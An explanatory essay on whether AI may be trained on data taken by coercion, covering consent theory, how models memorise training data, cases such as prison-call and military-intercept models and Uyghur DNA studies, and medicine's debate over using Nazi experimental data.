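# Training AI on Coercively Collected Data: The Ethics of Use and the Means of Tracing It

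## What coercively collected data is and how it becomes part of a model

In 2023 Securus Technologies, which runs telephone services in American prisons, began building AI tools from its database of prisoners' recorded calls. It trained one model on seven years of calls made in Texas prisons. The company wanted a model that could monitor live calls and pick out talk of possible crimes, according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*.

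Coercively collected data is data taken from people by force, under threat, in captivity, or through surveillance they could not refuse or escape. It can include phone recordings, DNA samples, photographs of faces, private messages and location records. Once AI developers obtain such data, it raises the questions of whether anyone may use it to train a model and whether people outside the developer can find out that it was used. The second question bears on the first because a ban that nobody can check will mostly restrain developers who would have avoided the data anyway.

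### Consent and the ways it fails

Informed consent is agreement that a person gives freely, knowing what the data will be used for and able to refuse without penalty. The idea comes from medicine. *The Nuremberg Code*, ten rules on human experiments that American judges set out in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors, begins with voluntary consent and requires the experimenter to disclose the experiment's purpose beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* divides the requirement into three parts: relevant information, a voluntary choice, and the mental capacity to decide. It adds that people consent to an act under a particular description. For example, a prisoner who accepts that guards may listen for escape plans has not also agreed to model training if nobody mentioned it.

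At least one reason for requiring consent in medicine also applies to collecting data. Protecting the patient's health, a common reason, mostly does not apply, because copying a recording injures nobody's body. But on the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels abuse prevention, consent rules exist to stop people from assaulting, deceiving, coercing and exploiting one another, which is what happens when a police force or a prison gathers data from people in its power.

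Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Physical coercion moves or confines the body, while volitional coercion acts on the will, as when a robber demands your money or your life. Both occur in data collection, as do failures of consent that may not be coercion, and all of these can be ranked roughly from worst to mildest.

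The worst cases of coercive data collection include compulsory DNA collection and holding a person down to take blood. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Signs of forced consent* reports that human rights organisations have denounced a government programme of compulsory DNA collection among Tibetans. A person who holds out an arm because the police would take the sample anyway has not consented either.

The next case is captivity with no other means of communication. A prisoner who wants to speak to a daughter, and whose prison provides only a recorded phone line, can refuse the recording only by not speaking to her. Whether this is coercion depends on what the recorded call is compared with. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1969 that "worse off" can mean worse than what normally happens or worse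 than what morality requires. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with what the owner owes the slave. The recorded call can also be seen either way, because it is better than no call but worse than the private family contact that many people think a prisoner should have.

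A serious argument against calling this coercion is that having no decent alternative does not by itself void consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if it did, a rich patient whose only hope is a very unpleasant drug could never validly agree to take it. Some philosophers reply that consent fails only where the proposal itself unfairly narrows a person's options. By that test, the prison call looks closer to coercion than the drug does, because the prison that provides the line has also closed off the other options (though the telephone company, which gains the recordings, did not imprison anyone). The US Code of Federal Regulations requires extra safeguards for research on prisoners because incarceration could affect their ability to make a "truly voluntary and uncoerced decision".

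Coercion is harder to recognise when people sign a consent form under threat, because the form looks like consent. The geneticist Yves Moreau has challenged dozens of papers that used DNA or biometric data from minorities in China. Pesquisa FAPESP notes that some of them came with signed consent forms, which the participants may have had no real chance to refuse. Suspicion arose because there was political repression where the research took place and state security agents were among the co-authors. Consent can be invalid even if nobody makes a threat. In medicine, a patient's well-founded fear that refusing will lead to worse care is normally enough to invalidate consent, even if the doctor never hints at it, and the presence of a police officer holding the form can invalidate consent in the same way.

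Covert surveillance does not fit the usual definition of coercion well. On that definition, a threat coerces only if the victim gives in to it, and people who do not know they are being recorded have not given in to anything. They have not consented either, and acting without consent can be a serious wrong even when it is not coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who takes advantage of a patient's anaesthesia to carry out an experimental procedure. The surgeon overrides no decision, since the patient was making none, but still commits a gross violation. Surveillance is easier to call coercive when people know about it and cannot escape it. Moreau calls the cameras, face recognition and DNA database that Chinese police use to monitor Uyghurs "a very effective psychological pressure tool". Some philosophers, including Scott Anderson, define coercion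 as using a large difference in power to constrain what another person can do. Surveillance of a whole population plausibly meets that definition, though a hidden microphone that nobody ever discovers probably does not.

In the mildest case, people willingly hand over data for one purpose and the holder breaks its promise by using it for another, as when the dating site OkCupid passed users' photographs to an AI company. These people acted freely on false information, and Kiener distinguishes coercion from manipulation. The Nuremberg Code, however, lists fraud and deceit alongside force and duress, and ends the list with any "other ulterior form of constraint or coercion". The word "other" implies that fraud is also a form of constraint. Kiener's narrower usage seems better, if only because a deceived user could have stayed off the site, while a prisoner cannot leave the prison. Under either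 usage, the users did not consent to what the company did.

Ordinary web scraping, in which software copies web pages in bulk, draws different complaints. Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) argues that generative AI products built on unlawful scraping rest on mass invasions of privacy and are incompatible with the right to privacy. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) adds the complaints that models partly compete with the authors whose work they learned from and that platforms claim a consent their users did not knowingly give. Courts have yet to settle much of this. The people concerned have lost control of something, or payment for it, but mostly they could have chosen not to publish. Scraping and coercive collection can still overlap. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) tells regulators to consider whether people know that their data is online, and scraping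 software will copy a leaked police file along with everything else.

### Collecting, training, deploying

A prisoner's phone call becomes part of a product through three acts: collecting the data, training a model on it, and deploying the model, which means using it or selling its use. Securus both collected the calls and trained on them, but often different people carry out each act. Suppose a police force takes blood samples, a university laboratory publishes the sequences as a dataset, a company in another country trains a model on the dataset, and a hospital buys the model. The police wronged the people whose blood they took. Whether the company wronged anyone depends on other facts, such as what it knew, what the model is for, and whether training exposes those people to anything new. The hospital is one more step removed from the collection. Data collected properly can also be misused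 later. For example, a clinic might gather scans with proper consent and then sell them to train a model for screening asylum seekers.

The wrong done in collecting data may well count against training a model on it or deploying that model, but it does not by itself make either wrong. Most of the ethical dispute is about how heavily it counts.

European data protection law makes similar distinctions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the EU's national data protection authorities, has considered models built by processing personal data unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and its developer runs it, regulators have to judge case by case how far the original violation affects the later use. If another firm runs it, regulators should also consider whether that firm checked where the data came from, for instance whether it came from a data breach or whether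 a court had already found an infringement. If running the model involves no personal data, the EU's data protection regulation does not apply to running it, and the original violation should not affect that use. A developer cannot establish this merely by asserting that the model is anonymous. National law may be stricter. The EDPB cites an Italian rule that data processed in violation of data protection law cannot be used.

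That answer concerns legality under one regulation, and running a model can be lawful and still wrong. In the anonymous-model scenario, though, much depends on the factual question of how much of the data a model retains.

### How training turns examples into weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce a prediction. The weights start out random, so the predictions are useless at first. Training adjusts the weights using examples from a collection called the training set.

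A transcript might contain the words "the judge set bail at ten thousand dollars". The training program feeds the model the text through "thousand", and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The program then computes an error score, called the loss, from the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. In base 2, the loss is 1 bit if the model gave "dollars" a probability of one half, 2 bits if it gave one quarter, and 10 bits if it gave 1 in 1,024.

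Next the program works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger. This is the slope, or gradient. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a slope of 0.5, the weight falls by 0.0005. The cycle then repeats with the next example, over millions of examples or, for large language models, trillions of tokens. Face recognition models train in much the same way on photographs, and the error reflects how badly the model matches pictures of the same person. When training ends, the developer can delete every recording and photograph, and the model will work exactly as before.

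Each example has therefore changed the weights slightly, and millions of other examples have changed them too. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a model can store by training small language models on strings of random symbols. These strings contain no pattern, so a model must have stored whatever it can later predict about them. As the number of strings grew, storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

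Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and a training set of 15 trillion tokens as typical of recent practice. If 3.6 bits per weight holds at that size, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or roughly 0.002 bits per training token. A phone call of a thousand tokens would get about two bits on average, enough to record the answers to two yes-or-no questions about it. Even this figure overstates the space available for the call's details, because the same weights have to hold grammar, facts and everything else the model has learned.

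Morris and colleagues use compression to distinguish storing a record from learning from it. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. Suppose a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the language, needs 100 bits to encode a sentence, and the trained model needs only 60. The 40-bit difference is what the trained model has memorised about that sentence in particular. Whatever both models can predict counts as generalisation. A model that completes a sum correctly may never have seen that sum, so a correct output does not prove memorisation. On real text, models memorised particular examples until they reached capacity, then increasingly learned general patterns. Morris and colleagues conclude that most modern language models have trained on too much text for anyone to tell reliably whether an average record was in it.

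Some records affect a model much more than the average record does. If a training set contains five hundred copies of one passage, the passage nudges the weights the same way five hundred times. Unusual records can also leave a stronger trace than ordinary ones. A model can predict most of a commonplace sentence from general patterns, so it has little loss left to reduce. It can't predict a prisoner's identity number or a rare surname that way, so it can reduce its loss on them only by memorizing them. Calls in a minority language might leave a stronger trace in a model trained mostly on English for the same reason. The size of the training set matters as well. A model trained only on one prison system's calls learns from far fewer records than a general chatbot does, so each record can have more influence on its weights.

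Developers also build models from existing ones, through fine-tuning or distillation. In fine-tuning, the developer copies a model's weights and continues training on new examples. The new model starts with everything the original learned, though the further training may overwrite some of it. In distillation, a new model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, and can do this without training on the teacher's original data.

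Studies disagree on whether memorised records pass from teacher to student. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, compared translation students with models of the same size trained directly on the original data. The students reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations word for word. They also showed 57% more extractive memorisation, in which a model produces the full memorised translation from only part of the source sentence. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for general language models. The teacher had memorised 1,955 examples that an ordinarily trained comparison model had not, and the student memorised 18 of them, about 0.9%. Distillation also lowered overall memorisation compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

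In both studies the teacher's abilities carried over to the student. If the newer result holds widely, a developer could train a teacher model on prison calls, distil it into a student model, delete the teacher, and sell the student. The student would be better at transcribing prisoners' speech because of those calls, but would retain almost nothing of any individual call.

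## How data taken under repression and in captivity has reached AI systems

Coercively collected data reaches AI developers by several routes. An army can train a model on conversations it intercepted. A prison can leave its recordings with a telephone contractor, which then trains on them. Scientists can publish work on blood samples that police gathered, and a government agency can turn photographs of arrested people into a test for commercial software. In the best-known cases, officials and companies admitted some of this, insiders leaked some, scientists described their own work in journals, and critics inferred the rest from circumstances; nobody found out by inspecting a finished model.

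### An army trains on its own intercepts

In March 2025 +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* revealed that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance unit, was training a large language model on millions of intercepted conversations between Palestinians in the occupied territories. The magazine investigated jointly with the Guardian and Local Call, a Hebrew-language news site.

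After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Unit 8200 first asked OpenAI for direct access to the underlying model, but OpenAI refused. (The army later bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft.) The models available at the time handled only standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and official letters, while the people under surveillance speak in dialect. Very few transcripts of spoken dialect exist on the internet, but the unit had a huge supply of recorded speech.

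The model needed examples of dialect, so even mundane calls were valuable. One security source gave the example of someone phoning to say they are waiting outside the school. An intelligence officer would learn nothing from the call, but "for a model like this, it's gold", because it shows how people talk. An army that trains a model this way has a reason to keep the calls of people it does not suspect of anything.

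The evidence that the model exists comes close to an official admission. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, described it in a public lecture in Tel Aviv in 2024. He said the team had set out to collect all the Arabic data Israel had ever held. Three security sources confirmed the project to +972 Magazine and its partners, as did Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, some of whose employees worked on it during reserve duty. The claim that the data included ordinary Palestinians' conversations rests mainly on the anonymous sources, though Sayedoff's lecture is consistent with their account.

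The best-known figure is less well supported, because only one source said that the unit had trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic. Surveillance supplied only part of those words, and nobody has said how large a part. If conversations averaged 1,000 words, ten million of them would provide 10 billion words, a tenth of the total.

The army's intended use of the model is clearer than its actual use. Sources said officers would be able to ask it questions about particular people. Goshen gave the example of asking whether two people had ever met. Unit 8200 already used smaller language models to transcribe and translate calls, and one of them flagged Palestinians whose words suggested "troublemaking". According to the sources, these tools had greatly increased arrests in the West Bank, partly because commanders who knew no Arabic could now search the material themselves. One source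 said a division commander might simply want a hundred arrests a month. Judging by the smaller models, the larger one would likely serve the same purpose.

The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and +972 Magazine could not establish whether anyone had deployed it. In April 2025 the New York Times, citing Israeli officers, reported that the military had used its own Arabic chatbot to gauge public reaction after killing the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in September 2024. The developers had drawn on decades of intercepted messages and transcribed calls, and the chatbot had trouble with modern slang. The chatbot was probably the same model or an early version of it. If so, the army had used it before training ended, though the reported use, gauging public reaction, is very different from choosing whom to arrest.

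The army did not answer specific questions from +972 Magazine and its partners. It said only that professionals oversee any use of such tools through a rigorous process meant to keep intelligence accurate. Even a perfectly accurate model would still have been trained on Palestinians' calls without their consent, which the reply does not address.

Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that other digital tools the Israeli army uses in Gaza apparently rely on systematic monitoring of all Palestinian residents, including data gathered before the war. It could not document when and where the army used them. One such tool, Lavender, scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that intercepted calls were among the factors in the score, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). At one point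 Lavender had flagged as many as 37,000 people. If the 10% error rate that +972 Magazine reports applied to all of them, about 3,700 were flagged by mistake. The army disputes that Lavender produced a kill list and says such systems only assist human analysts.

In August 2025 the Guardian separately reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to The Decoder's summary of the reporting, the storage began in 2022 and the system captured millions of mobile calls a day. Microsoft opened a review. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had found evidence supporting elements of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then switched off those services for one unit of the ministry.

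Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left the findings unchanged. Neither Microsoft nor the law firm it hired had opened any of the stored files. They relied on Microsoft's own business records because the company treats customers' content as private even during an investigation. Microsoft has therefore confirmed the storage and the AI services. The claim that the files held Palestinians' calls still depends on the Guardian's sources, some of whom, Smith conceded, had information Microsoft could not access.

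Nothing Microsoft has published mentions the language model, and the link between the archive and the training set is a reasonable guess. The archive was big enough, since a million two-minute calls a day, at 150 words a minute, would yield 100 billion words in under a year, but that does not prove that the unit used it. The Guardian's sources said that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, which would put it out of Microsoft's reach.

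### A prison contractor trains on captives' calls

Securus's president, Kevin Elder, openly described the company's Texas model to MIT Technology Review. Securus has disclosed much less about the work surrounding it. By late 2025, the company had spent about a year piloting a broader version at locations that, as Prison Phone Justice notes, it refuses to name.

The software can analyse texts, emails and video calls as well as phone calls. Scripps News describes it as a screening tool that flags material for human agents to examine more closely. Elder said that it can detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated". This claim is hard to test because, if the software flags a prisoner's angry talk about an enemy and nothing happens afterwards, the prisoner may have abandoned a plan or may only have been in a bad mood.

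Elder told MIT Technology Review that Securus's monitoring had helped disrupt human trafficking and gang activity and catch staff who smuggled contraband. The company gave no example of a case the new AI models had uncovered, so these successes may have come from its older tools. Judging the new models also requires knowing how often they are wrong. Suppose one call in a thousand involves planning a crime, and a model catches 90% of those calls but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 calls, it would flag 90 real cases and 999 innocent ones, so about 92% of its alerts would be false.

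Securus notifies both the prisoner and the person at the other end that it is recording the call. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prisoners' advocacy group Worth Rises, calls the arrangement "coercive consent", according to Wilkins in *Prisoners Alarmed to Discover That a Startup Is Training an AI*. Prison Phone Justice thinks prisoners probably do not know that the company also trains AI on the recordings. The relatives on the line are not in prison, but they too can refuse only by hanging up and losing contact with the prisoner.

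Voice recognition came earlier. John Dukes, a former prisoner at Sing Sing in New York, has said that Securus had tested it on him by 2019 and that he had to give away "another part of myself". Voice recognition can work without training a general model on prisoners' calls, because it needs only a sample of one person's voice to recognise that person later. The Texas model, by contrast, was trained on many people's conversations in order to assess other people's.

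The training data may include calls that Securus should never have recorded. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that, over five years, people in several states sued the company for recording confidential calls with lawyers. Securus settled some of the lawsuits and denies that it recorded protected calls on purpose. If such calls stayed in the database and nobody filtered them out before training, the models learned from them too. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened, because Securus has not released the training set.

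Money helps explain why a telephone company became an AI developer. Prison phone firms used to profit only by charging exorbitant rates for calls. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, they looked for new features to sell as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, capped per-minute rates for interstate calls. In 2024 the FCC also stopped the companies from recovering most surveillance costs through the price of calls, which would have left prisons and jails to pay. In October 2025 it reversed course, raising the caps and letting companies pass such costs on to callers, so prisoners' families may help pay for the software that monitors their calls.

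The Marshall Project reports that Ohio's lawmakers set aside $1 million for software to transcribe and analyse every prisoner's phone calls from 2026, and that LEO Technologies, a competitor of Securus, has lobbied in the state. LEO also sells a system that identifies speakers on prison calls. According to The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call*, the company offers on its product page to identify people "even when they don't want to be identified". Neither example shows that LEO trained a model on prisoners' conversations, though a vendor that processes every call in a state's prisons could do so.

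### Scientists publish what police can collect

In 2018 a Wiley journal published a study in which researchers trained software to tell Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces apart. They had photographed students at Dalian Minzu University in north-east China. The researchers described the training themselves, so the dispute is over whether a Uyghur student in China could have refused to take part. In 2019 four scientists asked Wiley to retract the paper. Wiley declined, saying that the paper was about a technology and not its application. That defence would be stronger for a general face recognition method than for software that outputs an ethnic label.

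In December 2020 the Washington Post and IPVM, a research firm that covers the surveillance industry, published details of a leaked internal report by the Chinese technology company Huawei. The report covered Huawei's test of face recognition software from another Chinese firm, Megvii, and listed a "Uighur alarm" among the functions that passed. Huawei said that this was only a test and that nobody had used the function in the real world. Megvii said that it does not design its systems to target ethnic groups. The report does not identify the photographs used to train the software. The software must have learned from pictures labelled as Uyghur, but they could have come from police files, students or the web.

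Police have apparently tested AI systems directly on detainees. In 2021 a software engineer told the BBC that he had installed emotion-recognition cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live. He said that police strapped people into restraint chairs three metres from a camera, and that the software analysed tiny changes in their expressions and drew a pie chart with a red segment for anxiety. He showed the BBC photographs of five Uyghur detainees on whom, he said, police had tried the system. The Chinese embassy in London did not respond directly to these claims but said that China guarantees the rights of all ethnic groups. The evidence comes from one anonymous engineer and his photographs. He described testing, and did not establish that the developers used the results for training.

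Far more papers deal with DNA. Forensic geneticists collect profiles from a population so that police can judge how rare a match is or estimate where a suspect's ancestors came from. The same profiles can train software to estimate ancestry. Two papers from 2019 used samples from hundreds of Uyghurs to study DNA phenotyping, the prediction of a person's appearance from their DNA. Both listed Li Caixia, chief forensic scientist at China's Ministry of Public Security, as an author.

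By 2020, Yves Moreau of KU Leuven in Belgium had counted more than 100 articles on the forensic genetics of Tibetan and Muslim minorities with at least one police co-author, according to Retraction Watch's *Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted* (2020). Researchers often receive authorship in return for supplying samples (The Intercept, 2021), so the police probably collected some of the samples used in these articles. A police officer's name on an article is therefore good evidence of police involvement, but it does not show what happened to the people who gave blood.

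Editors have usually retracted the papers for problems with paperwork. In the case Retraction Watch reported in 2020, the journal acted because the researchers did not have the ethics committee approval they had claimed in the article. Radio Free Asia's *Retracted study was based on unethically collected Uyghur DNA samples, experts contend* gives a similar reason for the retraction of a 2019 study of people in Xinjiang. Journals retracted the two phenotyping papers in August and September 2021, after questions about whether the Uyghurs had fully consented, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Two scientific journals retract articles involving Chinese DNA research*.

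In December 2021 the journal *Human Genetics* retracted a third paper, which compared DNA from ethnic groups across China. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that the editors had doubts about the consent process, and that three authors, including both lead authors, agreed to the retraction. One of the lead authors, Lutz Roewer, oversees a database in Berlin that police around the world use to interpret DNA samples. The Intercept reports that the database holds DNA from Roma people and from Uyghurs, and that ethicists presume the Uyghur DNA was collected without informed consent. Retracting a paper does not remove data from such a database, and anyone who trains a model on the database may never see the retraction notice.

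Critics outside the journals did most of the checking. The Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group in Washington, complained to *BMC Public Health* about a 2023 study of Uyghur residents of Tumshuq, a city in Xinjiang. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps (XPCC), a state organisation, controls the city. According to Nature's *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted* (2024), the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada already had the Corps under sanctions for abuses against Uyghurs when the study appeared. The journal retracted the study four months after the complaint. The advocacy group's *Retraction of XPCC Study by Prominent Medical Journal* notes that the publisher, Springer Nature, had also needed outsiders to raise concerns in 2021.

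The journal *PLOS ONE* retracted a study of DNA from hundreds of Tibetans after Moreau questioned the consent. He was troubled partly because the researchers had blotted the blood onto cards, a method that police forces favour, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The largest batch of retractions came in February 2024, when *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine*, another Wiley journal, retracted 18 papers at once. The stated reason, quoted by Pesquisa FAPESP, was "inconsistencies between the consent documentation and the research reported".

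These cases come to 24 retractions by early 2024, not counting the study that Radio Free Asia covered, which may overlap with another. That is a minimum, since other journals may have retracted papers too. Pressure on publishers has continued, and in 2025 Oxford University Press announced that it would stop publishing *Forensic Sciences Research*, a journal sponsored by the Chinese government, after criticism of the journal's papers on Uyghur DNA.

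The retractions establish that consent was unproven, but none of the stated grounds is a finding that anyone forced the participants. An editor in London or New York can ask for a consent form or an ethics certificate and see that it is missing or does not match the study, but has no way to interview a Tibetan villager about what the police said when the samples were collected. The case for coercion therefore rests on the circumstances, especially the reports of compulsory DNA collection among Tibetans. The phenotyping work was itself an attempt to build predictive software, but it is only an inference that samples from the other papers have gone into any particular company's AI model.

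### A government turns its files into a test

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the best-known tests of face recognition software. In 2019 Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont reported in Slate that these tests relied on photographs of people who had never agreed to take part, including people under arrest, visa applicants, travellers boarding aircraft and children who had suffered sexual abuse. Their evidence came from NIST's own documents, which few people outside the industry had read.

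NIST replied that other agencies collect the photographs during their own work, and that it uses them under the rules that protect human research subjects. It confirmed that the Department of Homeland Security had used the testing programme to evaluate software for child exploitation investigations. NIST said the department kept the images used in that evaluation and never transferred them to NIST.

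For a December 2019 study of demographic differences in face recognition, NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. The photographs were police mugshots, visa photographs, and pictures from applications for immigration benefits and from border crossings. Many algorithms wrongly matched different people far more often in some groups than in others, in some comparisons 100 times as often. Critics of face recognition have relied on that result since, and NIST could not have obtained it at that scale from volunteers.

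Coercion varies across these files. A person under arrest cannot refuse a mugshot. Visa applicants must be photographed to get a visa, and they agree to have the photograph used for an identity check, not for testing software. The images of abused children record a crime against them.

For these tests, a developer sends its finished software to NIST, which runs it on the photographs on its own computers and returns scores. The developer never sees the photographs, and testing on them does not directly train its model. The scores still influence what companies sell, because a developer that submits two versions will probably market the one that did better. In 2023 NIST split the programme into tests of identification and tests of other facial analysis, such as age estimation. It has continued to test software on government photographs.

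NIST also offers a free set of mugshots, the Multiple Encounter Dataset, to researchers and companies that develop face recognition. The dataset contains photographs from repeated arrests of people who have since died. Recipients can use it to test or train their systems, and NIST cannot see which they do once they have downloaded a copy.

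## What medicine decided about the results of criminal experiments

Doctors and scientists have argued since 1945 about whether to use results from crimes against prisoners. Their decisions are the nearest precedent for coerced training data. In both cases, the data usually exists before anyone asks to use it, and the person asking often had no part in collecting it. The most disputed results come from the freezing experiments at the Dachau concentration camp.

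### The freezing experiments

In 1942 the German air force was losing pilots who survived being shot down over the North Sea and then died of cold. Pozos writes in *Nazi Hypothermia Research* that air force commanders wanted to know how long a man could live in water that cold, what clothing would help, and how best to warm him after a rescue.

Sigmund Rascher, a doctor backed by the SS chief Heinrich Himmler, began the experiments that August with two trained scientists, Holzloehner and Finke. They put prisoners, some naked and others in flying suits and life jackets, into a two-metre tank of iced water at 2.3 to 12 °C. Holzloehner marvelled at how promptly the prisoners obeyed. Pozos points out that anyone who protested would have died at once, while those who got into the tank had some chance of living.

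The doctors measured rectal and skin temperature, listened to the heart through a specially built stethoscope, and analysed blood and urine. They then tried to warm the survivors with hot baths, heated sleeping bags, blankets and massage. Rascher also forced naked women to lie against some of the men.

Normal core temperature is 37 °C. The doctors reported that consciousness clouded at 31 °C, the heartbeat became irregular at about 30 °C, and people died at 24.2 to 25.7 °C. Core temperature kept falling after a person left the water, which explained why some rescued pilots died aboard ship half an hour later. Baths at 40 to 50 °C worked best for rewarming, while another person's body heat helped little. Alcohol made no difference to the rate of cooling.

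Nobody knows how many people the experiments killed. American army investigators counted 107 experiments and at least 13 deaths. A technician who had worked for Rascher said that 80 to 90 of the 280 to 300 prisoners died, and Cohen's *The Ethics Of Using Medical Data From Nazi Experiments* gives almost the same figures. Most of the prisoners were Poles and Russians, according to the bioethicist Arthur Caplan in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?* (2021).

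### Forty years of use, and a refusal

American troops found Himmler's copies of the secret reports in a cave, and Major Leo Alexander, a US Army doctor, wrote an assessment of them. NOVA's *Holocaust on Trial* quotes his initial opinion that the final report met "all the criteria of objective and accurate observation and interpretation". He urged American sea rescue services to adopt hot baths immediately, but later decided that the results were undependable.

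Other researchers used the results anyway. Pozos lists studies of how the body regulates its temperature, and studies from the years when surgeons hoped to protect the heart by cooling it during operations. Caplan found that armed forces in many countries had also used the results. Gillam (2015), in *Is it ethical to use data from Nazi medical experiments?*, dates the citations from the 1950s to the 1980s. The papers gave no sign that the data came from criminal experiments. Their references led to a report by Alexander in the files of an intelligence subcommittee, which Gillam notes did not make the connection with the Nuremberg trial clear. Caplan objects to this unacknowledged use in itself, because people lose sight of the crime once its results become ordinary knowledge.

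John Hayward, a biologist at the University of Victoria in Canada, designed and tested survival suits for people on fishing boats. He used Rascher's cooling curve to estimate how long the suits would protect someone close to death. He disliked using it, but said that "there is no other and will be no other in an ethical world".

Robert Pozos, whose history of the experiments is quoted above, ran a hypothermia laboratory at the University of Minnesota. He had put hundreds of volunteers into ice water but never let their temperature drop below 35 °C, the point at which hypothermia begins, so these tests could teach him little about patients near death. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Can Evil Beget Good?*, he was horrified when Alexander's report reached him, but he also saw how much he could do with it.

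Pozos planned to publish the report, with his own evaluation, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the editor, Arnold Relman, refused. Relman thought the experiments violated human standards so grossly that nobody should trust them. Pozos also approached Caplan, and in 1989 they held a conference in Minnesota, which some camp survivors attended. Pozos writes that relatives feared continued use of the results would express support for Nazi philosophy, while a small number of Dachau survivors thought it was permissible.

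Pozos then changed his mind. By 1992 he had concluded that scientists should be able to consult the data but should not cite it, and he kept it out of his own work. In a history he wrote later, he opposes using the data "as any kind of scientific benchmark", because that would treat the people who died as mere physiological specimens.

### Whether the data was any good

The surgeon Robert Berger published a long attack on the experiments, *Nazi Science* (Berger, 1990), in the journal that had turned Pozos down. He found critical shortcomings in their content and credibility. These included evidence of falsified data, according to The Times of Israel's *Dr. Robert Berger, who discredited Nazi medical experiments, dies at 86*. Berger said that the data "cannot advance science or save human lives".

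Cohen describes a discrepancy that Alexander had noticed in Rascher's records. Rascher's official report to Himmler gave the time it took prisoners to die as 53 to 100 minutes, but his laboratory notes gave it as 80 minutes to five or six hours. If the notes are right, a rescue service that relied on the report might stop searching hours too early. The prisoners' condition could also make survival times look too short, since emaciated people cool faster than well-fed fishermen.

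Pozos defends the data's accuracy, though he opposes its use. He argues that Holzloehner and Finke were competent, and that critics should not judge work from 1942 by later standards of statistics and reporting. The nonlethal part of the cooling curve resembled American records of pilots rescued from cold water. Later experiments on volunteers confirmed that body heat is a poor way to warm someone and that modest amounts of alcohol do not change the rate of cooling.

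These confirmations make the data more credible but also less necessary, because researchers who can check a Dachau result on volunteers no longer need the original. They cannot check the results for people cooled close to death, so they cannot be sure that those are right. The most celebrated finding, rapid rewarming, predated the Dachau experiments. Cohen credits Rascher with discovering it, but Pozos traces it to a Russian scientist's animal experiments of 1894 and to German work on guinea pigs. Pozos also thinks that the Germans could have learned most of the rest by cooling volunteers by two or three degrees. Only the data on fatal cooling remain unique, and Rascher's notes give reason to doubt them.

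Even the American expert at Nuremberg, the physiologist Andrew Ivy, took both sides on the value of the results. He wrote that the Nazi experiments had added nothing of significance to medical knowledge, but then wrote in a private letter of 1954 that they had "some very worthwhile results". *Nazi science* (1991), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, raised a different objection, that the journal had published the results in Berger's article to justify its stand against publishing them.

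Even if Berger was right about everything, that would rule out only the Dachau data, and results from other criminal experiments might be sound. Gillam calls it tempting to deflect the moral question by saying that the data is useless. A 1998 council report, included in the American Medical Association's *Release of Data from Unethical Experiments* (2022), concedes that bad ethics does not necessarily produce unreliable knowledge. Anyone who opposes using the Dachau data only because it is inaccurate would have to accept its use if it turned out to be accurate. Pozos, who thinks the data is accurate, still opposes using it.

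The "bad science" objection seldom applies to coercively collected training data. A recording of a prisoner talking to a daughter is good evidence of how people talk, however the prison obtained it.

### Phosgene

In March 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was reviewing a draft study of phosgene, a poisonous gas that factories use to make plastics and pesticides. The draft drew on wartime experiments near Strasbourg, in which a German doctor, Bickenbach, exposed French prisoners to the gas. Cohen says there were fifty-two prisoners, four of whom died, while Time puts the number of prisoners at forty. The draft called them "prisoners of war". Agency scientists learned who had run the experiments only because the phrase troubled some of them enough to look up the source.

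Twenty-two of them protested to the agency's head, Lee Thomas, and some argued that using such data "debases us all". Thomas barred the data from the report. He said similar information was available from animal experiments and the medical records of workers exposed by accident.

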